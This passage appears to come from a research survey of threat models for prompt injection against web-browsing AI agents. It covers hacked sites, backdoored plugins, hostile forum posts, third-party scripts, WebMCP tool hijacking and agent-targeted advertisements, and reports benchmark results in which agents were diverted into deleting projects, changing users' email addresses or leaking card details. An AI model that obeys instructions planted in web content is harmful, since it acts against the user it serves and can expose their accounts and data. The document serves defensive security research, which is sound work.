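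A hijacked subdomain usually gives an attacker less access than a hacked main site. Shadowserver, a non-profit organisation that warns the owners of hacked systems, describes a technique called domain shadowing, which the SocGholish group has used. The intruder gets into the account where the owner manages the domain name and quietly adds a subdomain that points to a criminal's server. The subdomain is a separate origin, so its pages can't read the main site's pages, and the intruder doesn't get the main site's records. But if the site has set its login cookie for the whole domain, the browser will also send that cookie to the subdomain, and the intruder may be able to use it to enter the user's account.

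Whether an agent trusts the new subdomain depends on how its harness identifies trusted sites. SPIDES lists exact origins, so it would treat the subdomain as untrusted. A harness that releases a saved card to any address under Walmart's domain would accept it. Matching the full host is safer, but it won't stop an intruder who uses the same account to point the main address at another server. That intruder controls everything the site serves but doesn't have the database on the old server.

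A hacked plugin can give an attacker as much control over many sites as their owners have, because plugins are add-ons that run on a site's server, usually with the same access to its files and database as the rest of the site's software. A script that a site loads from another company has similar power over the page, but not over the server. InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them* (2026) describes a buyer who paid a six-figure sum for more than 30 plugins with a total of 400,000 installations. The buyer's first change to the code was to add a backdoor, which stayed dormant for eight months.

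The backdoor became active in April 2026, and the affected sites began to serve spam. The Next Web's *Someone bought 30 WordPress plugins and planted backdoors in all of them* reports that they served it only to Googlebot, the program that reads pages for Google Search. A site owner viewing the pages in a browser would have seen nothing unusual. An intruder could use the same method to show hostile text only to browser agents, if the server can recognise them.

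WordPress.org withdrew the plugins on 7 April, but according to TechRepublic's *Malicious WordPress Plugins with Backdoors Compromise Thousands of Websites*, the malicious code survived a forced update. The buyer legally owned the plugins, so nobody had to break into the plugin company. WordPress doesn't review such sales.

Wordfence's *PSA* (2026) reports that an attacker put malware into ShapedPlugin's paid plugins, which customers then received through the company's official channel. The free versions were clean. A site owner who paid for a plugin and updated it through that channel could therefore install malware that an owner who did neither would have avoided.

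### The case for assuming an honest owner

The honest-owner assumption made by the defences above excludes intruders as well as malicious owners. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explicitly trusts the website's operator and servers, and puts any compromise of trusted components out of scope. This is acceptable in itself, because a security guarantee has to start from something trusted, and leaving hacked sites out doesn't imply that they are rare. Some researchers also argue that the assumption is realistic, but those arguments are weaker.

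Nikolić and colleagues argue that visiting an outright malicious site is unsafe with or without their defence, because the page can do harm as soon as it loads. This overstates the danger to a person with an up-to-date browser, because the same-origin policy still protects their other accounts. A hostile page threatens those accounts mainly through an agent, and a defence for agents should reduce that threat.

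They also point out that half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations. But an agent may open several sites in one task. If it chose each site at random in proportion to traffic, a task with four sites would stay within those domains only about 6% of the time ($0.5^4 \approx 0.06$). Real tasks aren't random, and people may use agents mostly on large sites, but a guarantee limited to those domains would still not cover many ordinary tasks, such as booking a table at a local restaurant.

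The third argument concerns incentives. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trust website owners because attacking their own users would bring "direct reputational risk". Nikolić and colleagues also mention strong incentives. This is a good reason to trust the owner of a large shop, but it doesn't apply to an intruder who has taken over the shop's site. If users find out, the shop's reputation suffers, while the intruder loses only access. A good reputation may even attract intruders, since people and harnesses are more likely to trust the site.

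The honest-owner assumption is more plausible for some sites than others, because owners with a lot to lose will spend money on keeping intruders out. A major bank is probably harder to hack than a restaurant's website that nobody has updated in years. But this difference depends on how well the owner protects the site rather than on how honest the owner is.

The assumption can also fail when nobody has hacked the site. In a scan of the web, Google found site authors hiding instructions to AI systems in their own pages. One told agents to change their conversational tone. Others asked AI systems to add certain context to their summaries, which Google considers benign, and some were meant to improve the site's search ranking. A shop owner who hides a line telling agents to prefer the shop's products may see this as marketing and not worry much about reputation.

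Defences differ in how much protection they lose when the site's owner is hostile. With the masking defence of Nikolić and colleagues, the agent reads the owner's parts of the page before choosing its next step, so an intruder's text could redirect it. The system of Chow and colleagues writes a complete program for the task before it reads any live page. A hacked forum could return false answers to that program, or change what an operation on the forum does, but it would have difficulty making the program visit the user's bank. Chow and colleagues don't claim this protection, and a test would have to check the error messages that their system uses to repair a failed program. Still, the design suggests that a defence could limit the damage from a hacked site without having to detect the hack.

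### How often attackers take over legitimate sites

Nobody seems to have measured what share of legitimate sites intruders control at a given time. The available counts cover particular criminal groups, sites that people chose to scan, or domains already reported for phishing.

One of the best recent counts of hacked sites comes from the police operation against SocGholish in June 2026. Shadowserver reports that the group had usernames and passwords for 1,441,695 WordPress sites, on 1,134,542 domains, at some point between May 2023 and May 2026. These would usually be enough to change a site's pages. Police removed malware from about 1% as many sites (14,971), including those of restaurants and garages. The larger figure better indicates how many sites the group could have taken over than how many were serving hostile content.

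Sucuri's *SiteCheck 2024 Threat Report* (2025) counted 1,176,701 infected websites in 70.8 million scans during 2024. The ratio of the two, 1.7%, isn't an infection rate, because users choose which addresses to scan, may scan the same site repeatedly, and are probably more likely to scan a site that already looks suspicious.

GoDaddy's report on the same year of scans lists 422,741 detections of search spam and only 18,622 of malware that steals card numbers. Intruders write search spam largely for search engines to read, so many of them already know how to put text meant for machines on other people's sites, which is most of what an attack on a browser agent requires.

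The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* lists 3,103,438 domains reported for phishing in the year to April 2026. Attackers had registered 74% of these themselves, and the other 26% count as compromised, meaning they belonged to someone else. In the Center's figures for May to July 2026, the compromised share was 19%, or about 215,000 domains.

These shares are probably too high. In *Phishing Landscape 2026*, Strutt and Piscitello (2026) count a phishing domain as compromised unless they have determined that it is malicious. As with Lim and colleagues, some of the domains counted as compromised probably belonged to attackers all along.

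There is less evidence about large sites. Before classifying their 690,502 phishing domains, Lim and colleagues removed any that were among the million most popular domains, which eliminated only about 1,000. This suggests that phishers rarely use popular domains, but the 1,000 include hosting services where anyone can create a page, and phishing is only one use for a hacked site. A trusted list restricted to large, well-defended sites would probably exclude most hacked sites, but it would also exclude the sites of most restaurants and garages.

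### The same page on two sites

Suppose a user asks an agent which headphones the members of a well-known audio forum recommend. An attacker has made a page that looks like the forum, with a notice telling agents to forward the user's email to a new address. In one version, the attacker serves it from a lookalike domain registered last week. In the other, the attacker has taken over the forum's server and serves it from the forum's real domain. The forum and the user's email provider are both on the harness's trusted list.

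To reach the lookalike, the agent has to follow a bad link or search result. The harness can detect that the address is not the forum's. It can also treat a new domain with caution, since Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* found that at least 10% of the generic domains (such as those ending in .com) registered in 2025 were on blocklists by mid-May 2026. In the hacked version, the agent goes straight to the forum because the user named it. The address is correct and the domain is old, so neither check would flag the site.

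The model could also compare the page with the genuine site. The security company Zscaler tested 26 models on an imitation of the cryptocurrency tracker DeBank that contained hidden text telling AI systems it was the authoritative site. SC Media reports that no model judged the imitation legitimate when the researchers also supplied the real site. Without the real site, two models judged it legitimate in at least one set-up, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. Such a comparison could expose the lookalike forum but not the hacked forum, where the genuine site itself serves the hostile page.

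In both versions, the worst-case model assumption means that the attacker chooses the agent's next action once the model has read the notice. Under the SPIDES rules, text from the lookalike is untrusted, so if the model reads it and then tries to change the email settings, the harness asks the user first. But on the hacked forum, the notice counts as the operator's own text, and the harness allows the change. The rule that protects confidential messages doesn't help, because the agent sends the email provider only the attacker's address, and the provider then forwards the messages itself.

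The hacked forum is therefore more dangerous to this user than the lookalike, even though the page is the same. A harness could remove much of the difference by trusting each operator only about its own site. It would accept the forum's guidance on using the forum, but would ask the user before changing any email settings, whichever site the agent had just read. This would interrupt the user more often during legitimate tasks that involve several sites.

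## The attacker who can only post content

A content-posting attacker can only do what any ordinary user of a legitimate site can do, which is post text or images where the site allows it. For example, an attacker who wants to mislead people asking about headphones can open an account on an audio forum and reply to a thread, without breaking into the site.

### What a platform lets a poster do

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of injection attacks on web agents, limits the attacker to posting content on copies of two sites. On the GitLab copy, the attacker can open an issue (a report of a problem with a software project) or comment on one. On the Reddit copy, the attacker can write posts and comments. The attacker can't change the layout, add a pop-up or edit other people's comments. This rules out most of the attacks that need control of the page, such as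 invisible form fields and pages shown only to agents.

Platforms also restrict posts through length limits, ranking and moderation. Length limits matter little, because an attack can be very short. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes an attack that needed only about 13 added words. Ranking matters more, because software often shortens a long thread before the model reads it, so a comment near the top is more likely to reach the model. An attacker might use bots to vote a comment up. Moderators can delete a hostile post, but agents may have read it by then.

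A poster can sometimes hide text without controlling the page's HTML. Reddit's spoiler tag covers text until the reader clicks on it. Chaikin and Sahib hid their instructions with this tag in the attack on Comet.

On an open-edit platform such as Wikipedia, an attacker can rewrite a sentence in the middle of an article, while on an append-only platform such as Reddit, the attacker has to add a comment or reply. A comment has a clear beginning and end on the page, so a harness could at least identify it as one user's words. A Wikipedia paragraph may have a dozen authors, and the displayed page doesn't show who wrote which sentence. However, other Wikipedia editors can undo a hostile edit, while Reddit users can't remove someone else's comment.

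Marketplace sellers also post content, but they are in a stronger position than reviewers. A seller writes the product's title and description and uploads its pictures. An agent can buy headphones without reading reviews, but it has to read listings to choose a pair. The seller also gets paid when the agent buys the product, so a slight change in the agent's choice is enough to make an attack profitable.

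### Why sanitizing doesn't help

A sanitizer removes scripts from a user's post but leaves ordinary sentences alone, including instructions to an agent. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Purdue University and Perplexity, places some injections in hidden parts of the HTML, such as code comments and hidden form fields, and others in visible text, such as a paragraph. A sanitizer would normally strip the hidden injections from a user's post but leave the visible ones.

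A site can't filter out instructions as easily as scripts, because honest reviews are full of instructions, such as "buy the larger size" or "charge them before first use". Some attacks also contain no instructions. Liu and colleagues collected 298 captions that a model had produced from tampered product images, and found explicit instructions in only 94 of them. The detectors they tested largely failed on attacks without explicit instructions. If a harness hid every post from the agent, the agent couldn't read the reviews that the user asked about.

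### What a post can reach

An attacker who can only post content can't run scripts on the site as its owner can, so anything they gain there has to come through the agent. However, the site may be one where the user has a valuable account.

A programmer who asks an agent to comment on a GitLab issue is probably logged in to GitLab and may own several projects there. An instruction injected into the issue could make the agent delete one of them or add the attacker as an owner. The same-origin policy doesn't help, since the issue and the project's settings share an origin. The programmer has no such account on a criminal's newly built website, so the criminal would first have to get the agent to open GitLab.

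The Comet attack began with a single Reddit comment but reached accounts on other sites. Comet posted the user's email address and login code in its reply, which was enough for the attacker to take over the user's Perplexity account. The attacker didn't need a server because the stolen data came back through Reddit.

Perplexity had difficulty fixing this. According to Chaikin and Sahib, they reported the problem on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity made a first fix two days later. A retest the next day showed that the fix was incomplete. The attack appeared to be blocked by 13 August, but after publishing their account a week later, Chaikin and Sahib found that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped such attacks.

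### Starting the attack and finishing it

*WASP* measures how often a post can make an agent do damage on the site where the post appears. Evtimov and colleagues designed it partly because earlier tests gave attackers too much power.

The researchers ran working copies of GitLab and a Reddit-like forum on their own servers, with real content copied from the original sites. They wrote 21 goals for the attacker, 12 on GitLab and nine on the forum, such as deleting a project, changing the user's email address or sending a scam message. They tested each goal with two simple user requests, such as upvoting a post, and two styles of injection, which gave 84 tests for each agent. One style put the whole instruction in the post. The other used a link that carried the instruction to the next page, since some agents keep no history.

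The researchers measured success in two ways. A GPT-4o judge read the agent's reasoning and actions and decided whether the attacker had diverted it from the user's request. Separately, a program checked whether the site had ended up in the state that the attacker wanted. These are some of the results:

| Agent | Diverted | Attacker's goal completed | User's task completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini, text outline of the page | 34.5% | 2.4% | 75.0% |
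| GPT-4o, text outline | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o, text outline, with a warning | 16.7% | 0% | 86.9% |
| o1, text outline | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, screenshots | 58.3% | 6.0% | 56.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshots | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |

In one attack that fully succeeded, the user had asked GPT-4o to upvote a post. The agent followed the attacker's link to the account settings, replaced the user's email address, saved the change and stopped.

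Most diverted agents never completed the attack. In nearly half of the GPT-4o runs the researchers examined, the agent took a first step for the attacker. It sometimes then returned to the user's request, but often it clicked on things that helped neither the user nor the attacker. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence". Without any attack, the agents they checked solved only 2% to 21% of the original, harder tasks on these two sites. The best of them, o1, also completed the most attacks.

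This explanation is plausible, and it means the low completion rates are not very reassuring. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and a more capable agent that starts to follow a hostile post is more likely to complete the attacker's task. Newer models may be harder to divert, but *WASP*'s original results can't show that.

Some of the defences available at the time gave little protection. OpenAI had trained o1 and GPT-4o-mini to give text from tools a lower priority than the user's instructions, but the attacker still diverted them in more than half the tests, even when the harness supplied the page as a tool's output. A warning in the system prompt halved GPT-4o's diversion rate but only reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 54% to 50%.

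The attacker in these tests knew what the user had asked for. With the warning in place, removing any mention of the request from the post lowered the diversion rate from 50% to 32% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23% to 7% for GPT-4o. A real attacker would usually have partial knowledge of the request, since someone who posts on a GitLab issue can guess that a visiting agent may want to comment on it.

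*WAInjectBench* nevertheless gives *WASP* an attack success rate of "up to 97.6%". That number matches the original paper's diversion rate for o1 on the 42 tests that used links, in which o1 completed the attacker's goal only 9.5% of the time. *When Bots Take the Bait* also reports diversion as success, with a range of 16% to 86%. Both figures are real measurements, but readers could easily mistake them for the share of attacks that ended with a deleted project or a stolen account.

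### Altered pictures and helpful comments

A seller can also attack through a product picture. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced VWA-Adv, a set of 200 attack tasks on copies of a classifieds site, a shop and a forum. In the image attacks, the attacker could change one picture of their own, by at most 16 steps on a 256-step colour scale. The picture took up less than 5% of the page, and people couldn't see the change. The highest success rate was 67%.

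Many of the agents used a separate model to write captions for images, and the main model read the captions. The attacker adjusted an image until the captioning model described it in words that suited the attacker, which could include an instruction. An attacker who had the captioning model's parameters could tune the image directly against it. Otherwise, the attacker tuned the image against several other image models and relied on the effect carrying over to the captioning model.

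Wu and colleagues also measured how hostile content travels through an agent with several parts. For the connection $e$ between two parts, they define

$$\lambda(e) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_e}\big[\mathrm{AdvIn}(c)\big].$$

Here $c$ is the message one part passes to the next, and $p_e$ is the distribution of those messages. $\mathrm{AdvIn}(c)$ is 1 if the message would lead to the attacker's goal if every later part obeyed it, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the captions are hostile in 80% of runs and the main model acts on them in half of those runs. Then $\lambda$ is 0.8 before the main model and 0.4 after it.

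In tests, adding a second model to check the agent's work reduced successful attacks by 23% when the attacker hadn't targeted the checker. But the checker also looks at the page, so a picture can mislead both models. When the attacker targeted both, attack success rose by 20% compared with an agent that had no checker.

The 67% applies only to agents that have already reached the picture. Wu and colleagues started each test on the page where the picture appeared and used only tasks that a good agent could complete when not under attack. A seller whose listing is on the tenth page of search results would succeed much less often.

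*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) reports higher success rates for attacks written in ordinary language. The attacker can't run code but can post comments or reviews, buy advertisements, or write emails and shared documents. The researchers tested the agents Browser Use, Do Browser, OpenOperator and OpenAI's Operator. The attacks caused nine kinds of harm, including password leaks, posts in the user's name and theft of local files. Success rates ranged from 80% to 100%.

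Their injections looked like help with the user's task, such as a comment claiming that the agent would get a more complete analysis from another site. This may partly explain why the rates are so much higher than in *WASP*, where a post might claim that an agent had to delete a project before it could leave a comment. The difference in harms also matters, since opening one page takes fewer steps than changing a project's settings.

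The harm a comment could do also depended on where the agent ran. An agent installed as a browser extension had the user's logged-in sessions, and could join a video meeting with the camera on if the user had already given the meeting site permission. An agent that opened a fresh browser on the user's computer started without those sessions but could reach local files. An agent on a remote server couldn't reach local files, and had logged-in sessions only if the user logged in to something during the task. Running an agent remotely therefore limits what an attacker can take, even if the agent is as easy to fool.

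### Posts that mislead research agents

An attacker who can only post content can do harm without making an agent click anything. Deep-research agents answer a question by running many web searches and writing a report with citations. Zhang and colleagues studied whether one altered post could change those reports.

In one study, three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, received 176 questions on 11 topics. Between 17% and 23% of the addresses they retrieved were on sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. The same pages kept coming up. For example, OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 questions about comparing products. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know a user's exact question, only which pages tend to appear for the topic.

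The researchers didn't post anything on the live web. They intercepted the search results and added a short recommendation for something that didn't exist, such as a Mexican restaurant near Austin. With $E$ for a run in which the search returned the altered text, and $M$ for a report that named the fake product or business, the overall success rate is

$$\Pr[M] = \Pr[E]\,\Pr[M \mid E].$$

With one page altered per topic, Co-STORM received the attacker's text in 60.6% of runs and named the fake in 50.6% of those, or 30.7% of all runs. Across the three systems, the text reached the agent in 57% to 76% of runs. The abstract also gives 38% to 51% as the share of generated reports that cited the attacker's text, but in the paper's results this range is $\Pr[M \mid E]$, which counts only runs in which the text reached the agent.

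The topic made a large difference. Once exposed, the agents named a fake roadside assistance service in at least two thirds of reports, but a fake cryptocurrency in no more than 30%. All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is old by 2026, so newer models might repeat false claims less often. The researchers couldn't test commercial systems without publishing false information, but they found that 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports were to user-written pages, against three of 748 for OpenAI's Deep Research. An attacker who can only post content would probably find it easier to reach Gemini's system.

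People already try this outside the laboratory. After an early version of the paper appeared, the moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements realised that someone was targeting their community and changed its rules. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 questions about such substances through Co-STORM. With one altered page, the reports recommended an invented compound 10% of the time. Excluding all user-written pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse.

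### When a post links to the attacker's own site

An attacker who can only post content can gain a site owner's control over what the agent sees by getting it to follow a link to the attacker's own site. *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks of this kind against two commercial agents, Anthropic's Computer Use and MultiOn. The researchers invented a brand of refrigerator, made a website for it with a credit card form, and wrote Reddit posts that sent agents there to complete the user's request. The harmful instructions were on the website, where Reddit's moderators wouldn't see them.

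When the agent reached the website through a Reddit post, it gave away data such as card numbers and addresses in all ten trials. When the researchers gave it the URL directly, the attack failed in all ten. Li and colleagues conclude that agents trust established platforms and extend that trust to the sites they link to. The difference is too large to be chance, but it could also have arisen because the Reddit post, unlike the URL alone, told the agent that visiting the site was part of the task. Posting the same words on an unknown forum would help separate the two effects.

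*MalURLBench* (2026) treats the decision to open a link as a separate stage, before the agent reads any hostile page. According to the paper, earlier benchmarks tested only what happens after the page has loaded. It proposes a defence called URLGuard, a small model that checks for disguised malicious addresses before the agent visits them.

A harness can also block the agent from leaving the platform. This keeps the poster from gaining a site owner's powers, but it doesn't protect the user's account on the platform. Five of *WASP*'s 21 attacker goals require the agent to open an address on the attacker's domain with stolen data in the address, and the restriction would block those five. The agent could still, without leaving GitLab, delete a project or set up GitLab to notify the attacker's server about new comments.

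The restriction also makes the agent less useful, because people often read forums to find links. A harness might let the agent follow links but withhold saved payment cards and other private data on the new site. A threat model that limits the attacker to posting must specify whether the agent may follow links. If it may, the model has to include an attacker who owns a whole site.

### When the attack changes only what the agent buys

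Suppose a user asks for the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200, and text in one seller's listing persuades the agent to choose that seller's pair. This is outcome manipulation, and researchers disagree about how much of it counts as an attack.

Piet and colleagues compare posting malicious content to changing a value in a program without changing the program's instructions. They include these attacks only when the attacker exploits the model itself. For example, they include a review of a $2,000 product that tells the model to ignore the user's budget. They exclude false praise for the second-best product within the budget, because it could also mislead a person.

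Wu and colleagues use a broader definition. Their attacker can succeed by making the agent choose an item, add it to the cart, or report the wrong colour or price. Most of their image attacks would pass Piet and colleagues' test, since nobody can see the altered pixels. The fake restaurant in the deep-research study probably would not, because the added sentence only recommends a place to eat and a person might believe it too.

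A good reason for the narrower rule is that no browser or harness can guarantee that reviews are true, so a defence that had to do so would always fail. But the rule depends on how easily people would be fooled, which these studies don't measure. A person who opened the thread about Austin might notice that only one comment out of dozens mentioned the restaurant, but an agent that received only a short search snippet, about a third of it from the attacker, could not.

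The same hostile text can also fall into different categories, depending on what the user asked for. A listing that gets the agent to add a pair of headphones to the cart is outcome manipulation if the user wanted a different pair, but control-flow hijacking if the user only wanted a summary of the reviews. *WASP* has a similar case on its forum, where one user request and one attacker goal both involve leaving a comment, but the user's is friendly and the attacker's is insulting.

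If the user only asked for a summary, the harness can use ordinary code to block any purchase. If the user set a limit of $200, the code can compare that limit with the amount the marketplace is about to charge and block the purchase of the $2,000 pair, however persuasive the review was. The code can't check whether the agent has chosen the best pair under $200, because the evidence for that is in the listings and reviews, and the attacker may have written some of them.

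## Advertisers, embedded services and message senders

The advertiser on the headphone marketplace can put text in front of an agent without owning the site or needing an account there, so it matches neither of the attackers described so far. The same is true of a company that supplies the site's customer-support window, an insurer whose prices appear on a comparison site, and anyone who knows the user's email address.

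Researchers group advertisers, embedded services and message senders in different ways. Chow and colleagues put advertisers and third-party sellers together with commenters and reviewers. Zverev and colleagues give third-party frames their own category, alongside attackers who run a site and attackers who post on one. Iqbal separates a third party that runs code in its own frame from one that controls only text that someone else's honest script copies into the page. Each grouping suits the researchers' own defence. If a defence treats all outsiders' text as untrusted, for example, there is little reason to distinguish advertisers from reviewers.

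A general threat model needs to know what an attacker can place, whether the attacker can run code, and which origin the browser assigns to the result:

| Attacker | What they can place | Can they run code? | Origin | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser in a separate frame | Anything inside the frame, or only text, pictures and a link if the advertising network forbids code | Often | The frame's own | A poster with code of their own |
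| Supplier of a script in the main page | Anything on the page | Yes | The site's | The site's owner |
| Supplier of a feed that an honest script displays | Text, and perhaps pictures or links | No | The site's | A poster |
| Sender of an email or chat message | A message in the user's inbox | No | The mail or chat site's | A poster who chooses the reader |
| Author of a crafted link | Text inside a web address | No | That of the site the link opens | A poster who needs no account |

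### A script in the page and an advertisement in a frame

A third-party script in a site's main page runs with the site's authority, as Google's map script did on Yelp. It can rewrite the page and submit forms in the user's session, much like a stored cross-site script. The site can remove the script at any time, but until then an agent on that page faces nearly the same danger as on a site the attacker owns. Iqbal's test excludes an attacker who controls such a script, because the script doesn't need the agent.

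An advertiser's frame may also contain code, which can change what the frame shows after it loads and record what anyone types there. The same-origin policy confines that code to the frame, so the advertiser can reach the rest of the page only by persuading the agent, as a reviewer would.

One of Iqbal's demonstrations shows how the extra code helps an attacker. He built a checkout page that takes card details through a payment company's frame. The page passes the frame only the amount to charge, so the company can't learn what the user is buying. In the attack, the company adds a field to its form that the user can't see, asking for the names of the items in the basket. A conventional planner, which reads the whole page at once, planned to type the names of both items there. A reviewer might also persuade an agent to copy the basket's contents, but would then need the agent to post them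 somewhere, whereas the payment company already had a form that would send them.

### How much of a page comes from third parties

Iqbal cites the 2024 Web Almanac, a survey by the HTTP Archive, which found third parties on 92% of pages and a median of 66 third parties on the thousand most popular sites. Third parties also load further third parties, and about half of websites display content that they didn't load themselves. Most of these companies are presumably honest, but an attacker could get in through any of them.

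Iqbal asked how much of this content a browser can recognise as third-party. Normally, a browser can link an element to a third party only if the element sits in that party's frame or loads something, such as an image, from that party's domain. If an advertiser's script adds a button to the main page, the browser treats the button as the site's own.

To trace which script created, inserted or changed each element, Iqbal ran a script in every frame before the page's own scripts. It wrapped the browser functions that make these changes. Whenever a page script called one of them, the wrapper used the call stack, which is the browser's record of which code is running and what called it, to record the script responsible. Some code has no address of its own, for instance because another script generated it while the page was running. Iqbal gave such code an artificial address that could be traced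 to the script that made it. If he couldn't identify a script, he counted its changes as untrusted.

He chose 1,386 popular websites across 15 categories and loaded the front pages of 1,270 in September 2026. The browser's ordinary method attributed 10% of the elements on an average page to third parties, while tracing attributed 22.7% to them. Across all pages, the browser attributed 58.7% of the third-party elements to the site itself. The median for pages with third-party content was lower, at 46.5%, because pages with a lot of it pull the total up. The browser also missed about nine in ten of the third-party elements that accept text or submit a form, which are the ones an attacker would most want an agent to use.

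The 58.7% is probably too high as an estimate of what outsiders write. It includes elements that the site created and a third party altered, even if the third party only added code that waits for a click. An analytics script that counts presses of the "Buy" button could make the button count as a third-party element. Iqbal also distinguishes parties by registrable domain (the part of an address that someone can buy, such as example.com), so samsclubimages.com counts as a third party on the website of Sam's Club, a retailer. In 22 of the 112 test tasks that involved a third-party element, the supposed third party was the site's own second domain.

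Even if the figure were much lower, a harness that recognises advertisers only by their frames would treat a large amount of third-party material as the operator's own words.

### Text that an honest script relays

Knowing which script added an element to a page doesn't always show who wrote its text. In another of Iqbal's demonstrations, a comparison site shows quotes from four insurers, each supplied by a script from that insurer's own domain. Insurer B's script isn't malicious, but it also displays promotional text from brokers. The attacker controls only some of that text and uses it to ask AI assistants to open Insurer B's quote. The user had asked for Insurer A's quote, but the conventional planner opened Insurer B's.

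The trace assigns the note to Insurer B, so the note can be marked as third-party. But if the comparison site's own script fetches and displays the quotes, which is also common, the trace assigns every word to the comparison site, and the attacker's note looks like the operator's text. Iqbal suggests distrusting whatever a script writes after receiving third-party data, though he hasn't implemented this. The rule would mark the note as untrusted, but it might also mark much of an ordinary page that way, since a site's main script may fetch data from many companies.

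A feed supplier is therefore similar to an ordinary poster. The main difference is that the site may never store or moderate the supplier's text, so the agent may see it before anyone at the site does.

### A compromised advertising kit

WebMCP, a newer draft standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), could give scripts in the main page another way to reach an agent. It lets a page offer tools that an agent can call directly, such as a checkout function, so the agent doesn't have to find and click the right buttons. The page's scripts register these tools in a shared list, and the agent chooses from it.

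In *WebMCP-Phalanx*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when one of those scripts is hostile. Their attacker is a compromised advertising kit or analytics script loaded into the site's main page. Because the script shares the site's origin, it also shares the site's list of tools. It can register a tool under a name the site planned to use, remove the site's checkout tool, or replace that tool with its own. It can also write instructions to the agent in a tool's description or in the data a tool returns.

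They defended the list by giving each script an unforgeable token for every tool it registers and requiring that token to remove or replace the tool. This is the same idea as Hardy's capability. Attacks that removed or replaced a tool succeeded in all 20 attempts without the tokens and in none with them.

The tokens did nothing about hostile text. For that, Lee and colleagues added a separate model that reads tool descriptions and results but can't call any tools. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and the attacker received the data:

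| Where the attacker put the instruction | No defence | Trust labels only | With the separate model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tool description | 69 of 80 | 71 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Data the tool returned | 42 of 80 | 38 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

The result of zero applies only to a fixed set of attacks. An attacker who knew the separate model's instructions and could see whether each attempt worked got 15 of 16 hostile descriptions through.

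The trust labels failed because they depended partly on whether a tool's script held a valid token, and the browser gives one to any script that registers a tool. The advertising kit gets a token the same way the site's own checkout code does. The fact that a site has loaded a script doesn't show how far the site trusts it. Lee and colleagues conclude that the browser would have to record which script made each tool, and that sites would have to declare which scripts they trust. They haven't tested either proposal.

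They also warn that a hostile script in the same origin can easily fake the clues to authorship available inside a page, including the call stack, which Iqbal's method relies on. Iqbal assumes that page scripts don't interfere with his tracing, and says that building it into the browser would remove the need for that assumption. His measurements of ordinary pages should still hold, because few developers of the scripts there have any reason to deceive him, but a defence against a hostile script would need the tracing built into the browser.

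A malicious browser extension is a different kind of attacker because the user installs it, and it can run on many sites whose owners never chose to load it. Lee and colleagues exclude extensions because these run separately from the page's scripts and with different privileges, so reasoning about what shares an origin doesn't apply to them.

### Advertisements written for agents

An advertiser who can't run code may still get an agent to click. In *AdInject*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) restricted the attacker to text, pictures and a link, with no knowledge of the agent or the user's request. They copied the formats of Google's display advertisements and served their own from a simulated advertising server. Their advertisement claimed to be blocking something the agent needed and offered a button that appeared to close it. In a refined version, a model inferred from the site's front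 page what visitors might want and worked that into the text.

On copies of a shop, a forum and a classifieds site, the basic version of the attack got GPT-4o to click the advertisement in 73% of tasks when the model received a text outline of the page, and in 94% when it also received a screenshot. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rates were 38% and 67%. In the browser tasks of a second benchmark, the lowest rate was 22%, for UI-TARS, a small model trained to operate screens. The attack still succeeded about 50% of the time against a system prompt written with knowledge of it.

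The agents often resumed their tasks after clicking the advertisement. GPT-4o, given both the outline and the screenshot, completed 46% of its tasks with the advertisement present and 45% without it, so a user who checked only the result would have had no reason to suspect the click.

These figures measure clicks. A click does no damage by itself, but it takes the agent to a page that the advertiser controls completely, so the advertiser is a site owner from then on. The researchers argue that the whole attack is realistic. They expect advertising networks' review to be lenient because the companies involved profit from selling space. They may be right, but no network reviewed their advertisements, so the experiment doesn't test this. The main results also come from a pop-up format, which is harder to ignore than a box beside the reviews.

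Attack success depends even more on the model. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on nine imitation websites. The attacker could use advertising slots, pop-ups, other distracting elements or ordinary page content, and revised its attempts based on earlier results. GPT-4o activated the attacker's button or link in 75% of these attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 69%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 4% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 2%. Neither GPT-6.1 Sol nor Claude Sonnet 5.5 exceeded 5.4% for any of the four kinds of content. The other four models, from the Qwen and GLM families, ranged from 41% to 60%.

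AdInject's rates are therefore a poor guide to agents that run on the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they may still be roughly right for agents built on some cheaper models. The low figures may understate the risk, since Huang and colleagues used a small model to write the attacks and a skilled person might do better. Their overall success rates are higher, at 10% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 15% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but these include attacks that add text to the user's own request. Those attacks worked about a third of the time on both models, and no advertiser could carry them out.

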